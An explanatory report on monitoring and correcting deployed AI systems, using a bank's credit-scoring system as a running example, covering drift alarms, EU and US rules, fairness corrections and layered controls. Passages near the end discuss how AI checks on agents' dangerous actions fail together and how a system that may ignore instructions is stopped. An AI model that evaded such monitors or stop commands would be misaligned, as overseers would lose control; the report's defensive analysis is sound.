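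Those percentages count each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. If each score is counted separately, staff would have to manage 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found the same gap at another site, where 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted by hospital stay but only about 4% when counted by prediction. Both figures are accurate, so a supplier could advertise whichever it preferred unless the rule specifies whether to count by stay or by prediction.

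In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false. The results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because an alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the model.

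### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides these tasks between the provider and the deployer. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and check how it operates in use. For the bank, that should mean recording each application's inputs, score, software version and result. If the supplier's software logs only the final decision, the bank can't calculate the PSI of its scores.

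Under Article 14(4)(a), the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. Like the stop button requirement, this duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, report back to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank can meet the basic monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law, so its financial supervisor may matter more in practice than the AI Act.

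Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The Commission originally had to adopt a binding template for that plan. The amended text in the European Union's *Chapter IX* instead requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the postponed duties begin for uses such as credit scoring. Guidance gives providers more flexibility than a binding template but makes plans harder to compare. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, lists Article 72 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products, so the postponement may not cover monitoring duties for those products.

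None of these four provisions sets a threshold, a maximum delay or a false alarm rate. A provider could comply on paper with a monthly PSI report that nobody has tested against a real fault.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

The United States has not settled these details for medical AI either. On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use (Covington, 2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that developers evaluate many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as patients and clinical practice change. Its six groups of questions included what should trigger closer evaluation and how hospitals define and respond to declining performance. The consultation closed on 1 December 2025. The document stated that it was not guidance and proposed no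 policy change.

The agency followed it with a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, which also covers monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is a top priority for the next 12 months.

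The most practical step so far is a contract for ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that studies patient safety, to monitor AI devices in real use. *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026) reports that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and that ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory and publish the results on public dashboards. ECRI's chief executive gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names when he described the project in November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

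In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) linked only 34 of the devices to registered prospective trials, and only three of those had studies that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The University of Maryland Institute for Health Computing, which is working with the FDA on drift, notes that no standard tools or datasets exist for monitoring AI devices in use.

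Staff can notice and report failures that no automatic detector was designed to find. ECRI has expanded its network for reporting device problems to include problems with AI. In its survey of 124 safety and quality leaders, nearly a third had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. The survey counted people rather than outputs, so it doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes.

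### What a checkable requirement must state

"The provider shall monitor for drift" gives an inspector almost nothing to check. A better requirement names the signal, the threshold, the longest acceptable delay, the false alarm rate and the action that an alarm triggers. For the bank, it might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | Delay | False alarms | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance of each application from past ones | d² above 7.8 | None, because the check comes before the decision | At most 2% of normal applications | Staff decide the application |
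| PSI of the week's scores | 0.2 | One week | At most one a year | The validation team investigates within two working days |
| CUSUM of errors in 40 daily rechecks | 8 | About eight working days on average if the error rate doubles | About one in 11 years if the error rate stays at 5% | Staff take over all automatic decisions |
| Applications from one device | More than 10 in an hour | Five minutes | At most two a week | The fraud team reviews them before any payment |

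The detection delay means little unless the rule also states the size of the fault. The CUSUM chart would take about three days to detect a tripling of the error rate but far longer to detect a rise from 5% to 6%. All four signals can also show nothing unusual while the system treats one group of applicants badly, so the bank needs to monitor differences between groups separately.

"False alarm rate" needs a definition too. In the base-rate example, it could mean the 2% of normal applications that the detector flags, or the 95.5% of alarms that are false. Iovine and colleagues use the second meaning, while Singh counts days with a false alarm. A supplier could keep a promise of "a false alarm rate of 2%" under the first definition and still leave staff with 1,998 false alarms a year.

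The right action depends on what caused the alarm. Retraining may help with a lasting change in the economy, but it would be a mistake if a data supplier had changed its format, because the model would learn from corrupted records. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) tested a system that could choose between retraining, alerting staff and restoring an earlier version. On all five test streams, the system retrained less often than a simpler rule before the first deliberate change, but it matched or beat that rule's overall usefulness on only one. Until automatic choices work better, a person should probably choose the remedy, with an automatic pause for the most serious alarms.

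## Bias filters and what they can correct

If the bank's system had always refused creditworthy applicants from one group more often than those from other groups, none of its alarms would go off, so the bank has to compare its decisions by group. To correct a difference, it must first choose which measure to make equal across groups, because it usually cannot make every measure equal at once.

### Three measures on one set of loans

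Suppose 600 people in group A and 400 in group B apply for loans, and the system approves everyone who scores above a single threshold. The table also shows who would repay, although a real bank never learns this about the people it refuses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Would repay | 360 | 200 |
| Approved | 300 | 140 |
| Approved and would repay | 270 | 126 |
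| Refused but would repay | 90 | 74 |
| Approved but would default | 30 | 14 |

One measure is equal selection rates. The bank approves 50% of group A and 35% of group B, so the ratio is 35/50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines cover jobs rather than loans, but the arithmetic is the same. Approving 20 more applicants from group B, for a total of 160, would raise its rate to 40% and the ratio to 0.80, which meets the four-fifths threshold.

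The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. If the bank approved 10 of 20 people in group A and 7 of 20 in group B, the ratio would again be 0.70, but one more approval in group B would raise it to 0.80. With 600 and 400 applicants, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 100,000 times. The agencies also usually look at the whole hiring process before its parts, so an AI screening tool that fails the test on its own could go unnoticed if later interviews offset the gap.

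Another measure is equal error rates. The bank refuses 25% of the people in group A who would repay (90 of 360) and 37% of those in group B (74 of 200). It also approves 12.5% of group A's future defaulters and 7% of group B's. Both differences favour group A.

The remaining measure is whether a score means the same thing in both groups, so that people with the same score should repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. For a yes-or-no decision, the bank can check whether approved borrowers repay equally often, and here 90% of them repay in each group. The bank could therefore truthfully advertise its system as fair by this measure, even though a critic could use the same table to show that it is unfair by another.

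### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a system cannot satisfy several common fairness measures together when the outcome it predicts is more common in one group. She studied tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In terms of loans, her result follows from an identity that holds within each group:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − r)

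Here p is the share of the group who would repay, v is the share of approved borrowers who repay, r is the share of those who would repay that the bank refuses, and f is the share of those who would default that it approves.

The identity follows from counting approved borrowers. Sound applicants who get a loan make up p × (1 − r) of the group, and for each of them there are (1 − v)/v approved borrowers who default. Multiplying the two gives the approved defaulters as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p gives the share of applicants who would default that are approved, which is 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group A and 1 × 0.111 × 0.63 = 7% for group B.

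If the bank improved its model so that it refused only 25% of sound applicants in group B, as in group A, while 90% of approved borrowers in both groups still repaid, it would approve 8.3% of group B's future defaulters and 12.5% of group A's. The only factor that still differs is p/(1 − p), and the bank cannot change that by choosing a different threshold. Apart from trivial cases, such as approving no sound applicants, the conflict disappears only if the groups repay equally often or every approved borrower repays.

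However, a difference in repayment may come from the loan terms rather than the borrowers. If the bank has charged group B higher interest for years, more of its members will have defaulted because their loans were harder to repay. The identity still holds, but it gives the bank no reason to accept the difference as natural.

A regulator can calculate selection rates on the day of the decisions but has to wait for repayment records to calculate the other measures. This makes selection rates a practical first check for bias, but they are a poor final target because a bank can equalise them by approving people who will default, which leaves those borrowers worse off.

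### Correcting the data or the training

Before training, the bank can change the records. Deleting the column that gives each person's group usually achieves little, because district, school and employer can reveal much the same information. A more useful step is to reweight the records so that group and repayment are no longer linked. Each record gets the weight

weight = (share in the group × share with the outcome) / share with both

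If the bank had training records like the 1,000 applicants above, 40% would be in group B, 56% would have repaid, and 20% would be in group B and have repaid. Group B's repayers get a weight of 0.4 × 0.56 / 0.20 = 1.12, while its defaulters get 0.88. After the same step for group A, 56% of the weighted records in each group show repayment. The weighting helps if the original difference came from bad records or unfair treatment. If the difference will continue, the model will overestimate group B's chance of repaying.

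During training, developers can add a penalty for unequal results:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The model learns by making this total as small as possible, and λ determines how much accuracy the developers will give up for a smaller gap. Suppose one version of the model has an error rate of 20.8% and a gap of 12 percentage points, and another has 21.5% and 4 points. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.214 and 0.217, so training favours the more accurate version. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.232 and 0.223, so training favours the version with the smaller gap. Developers can easily set λ in a settings file without documenting their choice.

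Both methods need group data during training, but the finished model can decide each case without knowing the applicant's group.

### Correcting finished scores

Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), leaves the trained model alone and changes how the bank turns scores into decisions. To equalise both error rates, the bank would do the following:

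1. Collect cases with known outcomes and record each person's group.
2. For each group and each possible threshold, calculate the share of sound applicants approved and the share of future defaulters approved.
3. Add the results the bank could get by choosing at random between thresholds, including approving everyone or no one.
4. Find the pairs of rates that both groups can reach, and pick the pair with the lowest cost of errors.
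5. Look up each new applicant's group and apply that group's threshold or lottery.

The lottery is necessary when the score predicts repayment better for one group than the other. Suppose a lower threshold for group B would approve another 50 people, 24 of whom would repay. The bank would then approve 75% of the group B applicants who would repay, the same as in group A, but it would also approve 20% of those who would default, compared with 12.5% in group A.

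If the bank counts every mistake equally, the best common result is 75% and 20%. Reaching it requires the bank to make worse decisions about group A. It would use the normal threshold for 88% of the group, approve 9% regardless of score and refuse 3% regardless of score.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | Sound applicants refused | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 792 | 164 | 44 |
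| Equal refusal rates for sound applicants | 790 | 140 | 70 |
| Both error rates equal | 772 | 140 | 88 |

The middle row shows a weaker version of the method, which equalises only the refusal rate for sound applicants. The bank lowers group B's threshold and leaves group A's alone, which results in 2 fewer correct decisions per 1,000. Equalising the other error rate as well adds 18 more mistakes, all of them extra defaults in group A, with no benefit to anyone in group B. The lottery would also refuse about nine people in group A whose scores qualified them for a loan, and the bank would find it hard to explain those refusals to them.

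Plain accuracy understates the cost to the bank. Suppose one default loses as much as five sound loans earn. Measured in units of what one sound loan earns, the bank's profit falls from 176 under a single threshold to 70 under the weaker version, and becomes a loss of 20 under the full version. The bank could set the method to weigh defaults more heavily, but the method would then choose a stricter common result and equalise the groups partly by refusing more people in group A who would have repaid. In this example the weaker version is clearly better than the full one, and collecting information that predicts repayment more accurately for group B would be better still.

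### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

All these corrections require the bank to know which group each person belongs to, at least for a sample. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. The article doesn't set a fairness measure or a maximum gap, although a draft European standard on bias may add detail.

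EU privacy law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion and health. The Digital Omnibus added an exception in a new Article 4a, which Osborne Clarke reproduces. A provider may use such data to detect and correct bias in a high-risk system if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access and reuse, apply strong security, prevent other parties from accessing the data and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

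Article 4a also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, use sensitive data under the same safeguards. They may do so only if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This matters to a bank that buys its scoring software, since the software company may never see the bank's applicants. But the clause does not require these organisations to look for bias, so a deployer can avoid finding it by not collecting the data.

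The exception fits some corrections better than others. A provider needs ethnicity data for a limited time to reweight its training records. With Hardt, Price and Srebro's method, the bank would need the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system ran. It would struggle to show that this was strictly necessary if a change in training could achieve a similar result. Article 4a permits only the use of data, so a lender that wanted separate thresholds by ethnicity would still have to justify them under equality law.

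### The ban on adjusted test scores in US employment

In the United States, the main obstacle is disparate treatment, one of two theories of discrimination under Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. National Law Review describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination, such as rejecting someone because of her race, and disparate impact as the effect of a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group. Disparate impact can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate.

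An employer can commit disparate treatment by correcting a disparate impact. The US Employment Service once addressed a large racial gap in scores on its general aptitude test by converting them to percentiles within each racial group. A Black applicant in the top tenth of Black test-takers got the same percentile as a white applicant in the top tenth of white test-takers. The National Academies found some evidence that the test's scores correlated less strongly with supervisors' ratings for Black workers than for white workers. Hardt, Price and Srebro's method has to use a lottery when predictive power differs between groups in this way.

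In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise changing the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (*Unlawful employment practices*, 1995). An AI hiring score probably counts as an employment test, and if so, applying group-specific thresholds to it is illegal. Yet the same section makes employers liable for a practice that has a disparate impact if they cannot show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. They can also be liable if they refuse to adopt an alternative that would serve them as well with less impact.

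New Haven's fire department faced both risks in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. White firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that the city had broken Title VII by acting on race without a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026

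Executive Order 14281, signed in 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, still lists AI in hiring as a focus in its plan. But the law firm expects the order to make unintentional discrimination by such tools difficult to investigate. The order therefore weakens enforcement against what is probably the most common kind of bias in AI systems.

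In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the EEOC's guidelines, including those with the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional because they push employers into decisions based on race. Under its reading of Title VII:

- The employer only has to show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job-related.
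- The person suing must show that the particular practice caused the gap.
- The person suing must also prove that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller gap.

A rejected applicant who challenges an AI hiring tool would find these conditions very hard to meet. To propose an equally effective alternative, she would need to know how well the existing model predicts job performance, and the company that sells it has little reason to tell her.

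The opinion also makes some corrections legally risky. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally accurate hiring models and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. The chosen model does not use anyone's race, but on this argument the choice could be unlawful. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which penalises an employer for refusing an equally effective alternative with less impact. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not repeal the statute or bind the courts, and it does not address age discrimination.

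OPM, the government's personnel office, has deleted references to the guidelines from federal hiring rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, and other agencies could keep applying the guidelines after the rescission. The EEOC has also proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports that employers and other organisations file with it (EEOC, 2026), which would leave regulators with less data for detecting gaps.

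Credit rules have changed faster. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule also restricts another way to correct a gap, the special purpose credit programmes that for-profit lenders run for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

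The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three co-plaintiffs have sued, arguing that it undoes 50 years of fair lending protection. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). For now, a US bank that approves 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another does not break Regulation B on those figures alone. The law is less clear for home loans, because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

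### Should groups have different thresholds?

The case for separate thresholds starts from the 37% of sound applicants in group B who cannot get a loan. A single threshold treats applicants with equal scores the same, but the score may predict repayment less accurately for one group than for another. If many people in group B pay rent in cash, the bank's records omit years of reliable payments, and group B applicants who score 60 may be more likely to repay than group A applicants with the same score. A lower threshold for group B would partly correct for this, and the bank could introduce it in an afternoon without retraining the model.

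The case against separate thresholds for each group is strongest when the score means the same in both groups. Two applicants with the same score are then equally likely to repay, but the bank would approve one and refuse the other because of her group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) shows that, in decisions to release defendants before trial, a single risk threshold is best for public safety, while several common fairness rules require different thresholds for different races. At the bank, the 50 extra people approved in group B would include 26 who default, and a default can affect a borrower for years. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that racial preferences shift burdens onto other people and rely on arbitrary categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic".

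The argument therefore depends largely on whether the scores mean the same thing in both groups, which the bank can investigate. If people in group B repay more often than people in group A with the same score, the bank is underrating them and should fix the score, for instance by adding rent payments. Adding rent payments helps everyone who pays rent in cash, including people in group A, and the bank doesn't need group data when it decides on a loan. If the scores already mean the same thing, a separate threshold is an openly redistributive policy. A legislature might reasonably choose it, but engineers should not introduce it as a technical repair.

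### Language models in hiring

Developers can't easily set a threshold for a language model that reads a whole résumé and writes a recommendation. Researchers often test these models with pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the name. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives models identical résumés under different names and asks three hiring questions, including how qualified the candidate is. If the answers differ consistently, the name must be the cause.

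The easiest correction is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies, which used simplified tests, suggested that such instructions could remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details added, the anti-discrimination instructions stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet as well as in models with public weights.

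When bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. A filter that looked only for disadvantage to Black or female candidates would have missed it, even though Title VII also protects white and male candidates. Deleting names would not have been enough, because the models could infer a candidate's group from clues such as the college attended.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' internal values while they ran. They first found a direction in those values that corresponded to race or gender, by comparing the model's response to different groups. The edit sets every candidate's position along that direction to the same neutral value:

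h′ = h − (h · v − m) × v

Here h is the list of internal values, v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the neutral value. If m is 1 and two candidates' positions along v are 3 and −1, both move to 1 while the rest of their values stay the same. This change usually cut the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. The result held in the realistic settings where instructions had failed, even though the directions came from simple artificial examples.

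This is good evidence that internal edits are more reliable than instructions, at least for the 2025 models in the study. But an employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot edit its internal values, so the duty to correct bias this way would have to fall on the provider. The paired tests also measure only whether the model reacts to signs of race or gender. An edited model could still reject more good candidates from one group because it overvalues unpaid internships, which fewer people in that group could afford to take. And results from hiring do not show how a model would treat loan applicants.

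An output filter could block a recommendation that mentioned a candidate's race, but the models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so the filter would have had little to detect.

### Differences that no single decision shows

Each of the 74 people refused in group B might get a plausible letter citing income or a short credit history. A filter that checks one letter at a time cannot compare it with the others. The bank could resubmit an application under a different name and see whether the answer changes, but this test would miss a gap caused by district or income. Sending doubtful refusals to staff does not solve the problem either, since human reviewers can discriminate too.

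The bank therefore has to add up many decisions, and how many depends on the size of the gap. If groups A and B make up 60% and 40% of applicants, a single day's 400 applications would give the bank more than an 80% chance of detecting a gap between approval rates of 50% and 35%. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, and the bank approves 47% of them and 50% of everyone else, it would need about 2,200 applications from that group to have the same chance of detecting the gap. Those would take more than two years to arrive, and by then the bank would probably have changed the model several times.

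Drift can undo a correction that worked at first. Suppose the bank lowers group B's threshold so that it approves 75% of the group's sound applicants. A large employer in their district then cuts overtime. Incomes and scores fall, although most of these people would still repay, and the same threshold now approves only 60% of the group's sound applicants. The bank won't notice unless it keeps checking by group. In the EU that may mean collecting ethnicity data again, because Article 4a requires deletion once the bias has been corrected. A provider could argue that recurring bias has not yet been corrected, but guidance allowing a small, well-protected sample for regular checks would be better.

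Correcting for one characteristic at a time can also hide a problem. In this example, each group has 100 men and 100 women.

| Approved out of 100 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 40 |
| Group B | 40 | 60 |

The bank approves half of all men, half of all women, half of group A and half of group B, so every ratio it normally reports is 1.0. But women in group A get loans only two-thirds as often as men in group A or women in group B.

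Checking every combination of sex, ethnic group and age band can make fair decisions look biased, because each combination contains few people. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of 25 in each. Even if the bank treated everyone alike and approved half of all applicants, four or five combinations would fall below four-fifths of the overall rate by chance. The four-fifths rule instead compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. Among 40 groups this small, the highest rate is likely to be around 70% by chance, so most of the others would fail. A regulator that wants combinations checked should therefore set a minimum group size, let the bank pool several months of decisions for smaller groups, and require a test of statistical significance that allows for the number of comparisons.

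## How the controls work together and depend on people

The bank now has a $50,000 limit on automatic approvals, several detectors, a bias correction and an emergency stop. A single fault can involve all of these controls, and whether they contain it depends partly on what they have in common and partly on the staff who respond.

### One fault from start to finish

Suppose the company that supplies the bank's payroll data starts counting some people's pay twice. This doubles the recorded income of 80 applicants a day, a fifth of all applicants, and the system approves 25 loans a day that it should refuse. The $50,000 limit sends 2 of these to staff, and the check for unusual applications sends another 3. The other 20 applicants get loans they may be unable to repay. The rule that ties loan size to a checked income does not help, because it relies on the same payroll data.

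The daily staff rechecks can catch the fault because they use the applicants' own payslips. The fault roughly doubles the error rate, and the CUSUM chart takes about eight working days to detect the increase. By then the bank has approved about 160 bad loans. It could have found the fault sooner, because staff were already correcting the same doubled income in five referred applications a day. If the bank had required them to record the reason for each correction, somebody might have noticed the pattern in the first day or two.

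When the alarm goes off, staff take over all the decisions, and by the end of the day 280 people are waiting. The next morning an engineer traces the errors to data from the payroll company. The manager turns automatic decisions back on for applications that don't use that data, which clears about 224 of those waiting, and staff continue to decide the rest. Once the payroll company has corrected its records and engineers have tested them, two managers sign off on a full restart. The bank still has to contact the 160 borrowers, because stopping the system doesn't help people who already have a loan.

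### A graduated response

The bank can take measures between running the system normally and shutting it down. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider a similar range.

| Step | What the bank does | When it is useful | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Cuts the maximum from 40 automatic approvals an hour to 10 | The alarm may be false | The monitoring program or any analyst on duty |
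| Restrict a function | Sends applications with the supplier's data to staff | Engineers know which cases are affected | The shift supervisor |
| Return to an earlier version | Restores the previous model after testing it on recent applications | The fault began with an update | The head of engineering, with the validation team's agreement |
| Suspend | Sends every application to staff, but leaves the system connected | Many cases are affected and the cause is unknown | Any duty manager |
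| Stop | Revokes the system's access and holds unpaid loans | The system may ignore instructions, or the harm is severe | Any duty manager |

Switching back to an earlier version would not have helped with the payroll fault, because the old model would have read the same doubled incomes. The manager therefore needs some idea of the cause before deciding to switch back.

The first response to an alarm should depend on how often that alarm is false. Starting with the mildest step and working upwards gives a serious fault more time to do harm. The CUSUM chart very rarely raises a false alarm, so the bank can reasonably suspend the system first and relax the restriction as engineers learn more. A detector that raises several false alarms a day should trigger a much milder response, such as a check by staff.

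As with the emergency stop, moving to a stricter step should be easier than moving back, and no one should lose a bonus for ordering the stricter step.

### Why layers do not simply multiply

Suppose three layers of control miss 5%, 10% and 20% of faults. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose a shared cause disables all three layers in 5% of cases, and they fail independently in the other 95%. The share that gets through is

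0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%

The shared cause accounts for nearly all of this. If the bank halved the miss rate of every layer, 5.0% of faults would still get through. If it halved the frequency of the shared cause instead, the figure would fall to 2.6%.

Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer's miss rate, including faults from the shared cause, would be 9.75%, 14.5% and 24%. An inspector who multiplied these rates would expect 0.34% of faults to pass all three layers, but the true figure is 15 times as high. The extra layers are still worth having, because the best one alone would miss almost twice as many faults as all three together.

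Real controls can come close to either extreme. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI checks that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions missed 5.2% together, rather than the 1.1% predicted if their misses were independent. Fixed rules and one AI check together missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%.

Using separate developers does not guarantee independent failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested engineers' hope that programs written by different people to the same specification would fail on different inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A later replication with 48 versions, written by AI coding agents using 23 different models, also found substantial shared failures.

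Buying the monitor from a different AI company may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggested overlapping training data as one reason.

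| What the controls share | What could fail together at the bank | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | The score, the income rule and the check for unusual applications | Recheck a sample against payslips |
| Training data | The model and a detector that both learned from loans made before a recession | Track early missed payments |
| AI supplier | A chatbot and the AI filter that checks its answers | Add fixed rules for account numbers and loan terms |
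| Logs | The drift alarm, the bias report and the hourly count of approvals | Count approvals again in the payment system, and treat missing logs as an alarm |
| Cloud account | The scoring system, its monitor and the stop command | Give the stop command its own account and login |

Particle physicists face a similar problem with equipment that stores dangerous amounts of energy. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes the separate safety system at ATLAS, a detector at the CERN laboratory. It can put equipment into a safe state without the routine control system, and it uses different technologies, signal paths and power sources so that the two systems are less likely to fail together. The bank can't afford to duplicate everything, so it should probably start with the stop command and the data for its daily rechecks.

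### How one control can undermine another

A bias correction can look like drift. Suppose the bank adds rent payments to its scores, which raises the scores of many people in group B. The five score bins, which each held 20% of applications, now hold 8%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 32%. The PSI is 0.23, above the alarm threshold of 0.2. If the monitoring team doesn't know about the correction, it may restore the earlier version and bring the bias back. To avoid this, the bank could run last month's applications through the corrected model before release and use those scores as the new reference.

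A filter can also hide a fault from the monitor. Suppose 2 of the 20,000 answers the bank's chatbot generates each day normally contain another customer's details, and a filter blocks 99% of such answers. A faulty update raises the number to 200, so about two a day now reach customers. If staff review a random 100 delivered answers each day, they will find one of these leaks about once in 100 days. But the number of blocked answers has risen from about 2 a day to about 198, so the monitor should count blocked answers as well as check delivered ones.

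Frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond to real ones, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. A more sensitive detector can therefore be less effective. If a detector catches 95% of anomalies but raises so many false alarms that staff properly check only 60% of its alerts, the bank acts on 57% of anomalies. If another detector catches 80% and staff properly check 95% of its alerts, the bank acts on 76%. These figures are invented, but the bank could measure its own by recording how long staff spend on each alert and what they decide.

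Several controls may also rely on the same staff. The bank's staff can decide 120 applications a day only if they do nothing else. Rechecks and alarms take up about 16 of their 40 hours, leaving time for about 72 applications. The restriction after the payroll fault sends them 80 a day, so the queue grows by 8 a day, although a capacity of 120 would have been enough. Cancelling the rechecks would free up time but make the bank less likely to notice a second fault in the decisions that are still automatic.

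Staff may also make worse decisions than the system they replace. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. The two methods performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. During a short shutdown, the bank could therefore have staff decide simple applications first and give the harder ones to experienced colleagues.

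Human decisions can undo a bias correction too. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an earlier finding that racial disparities in bond decisions grew after courts introduced a risk assessment tool, because judges overrode it more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The bank should therefore compare both the system's recommendations and the final decisions by group.

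### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already been paid to do sums or decided how much of a small loan to repay, so participants earned more if they chose well.

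One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 477 received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and 474 from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women instead. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

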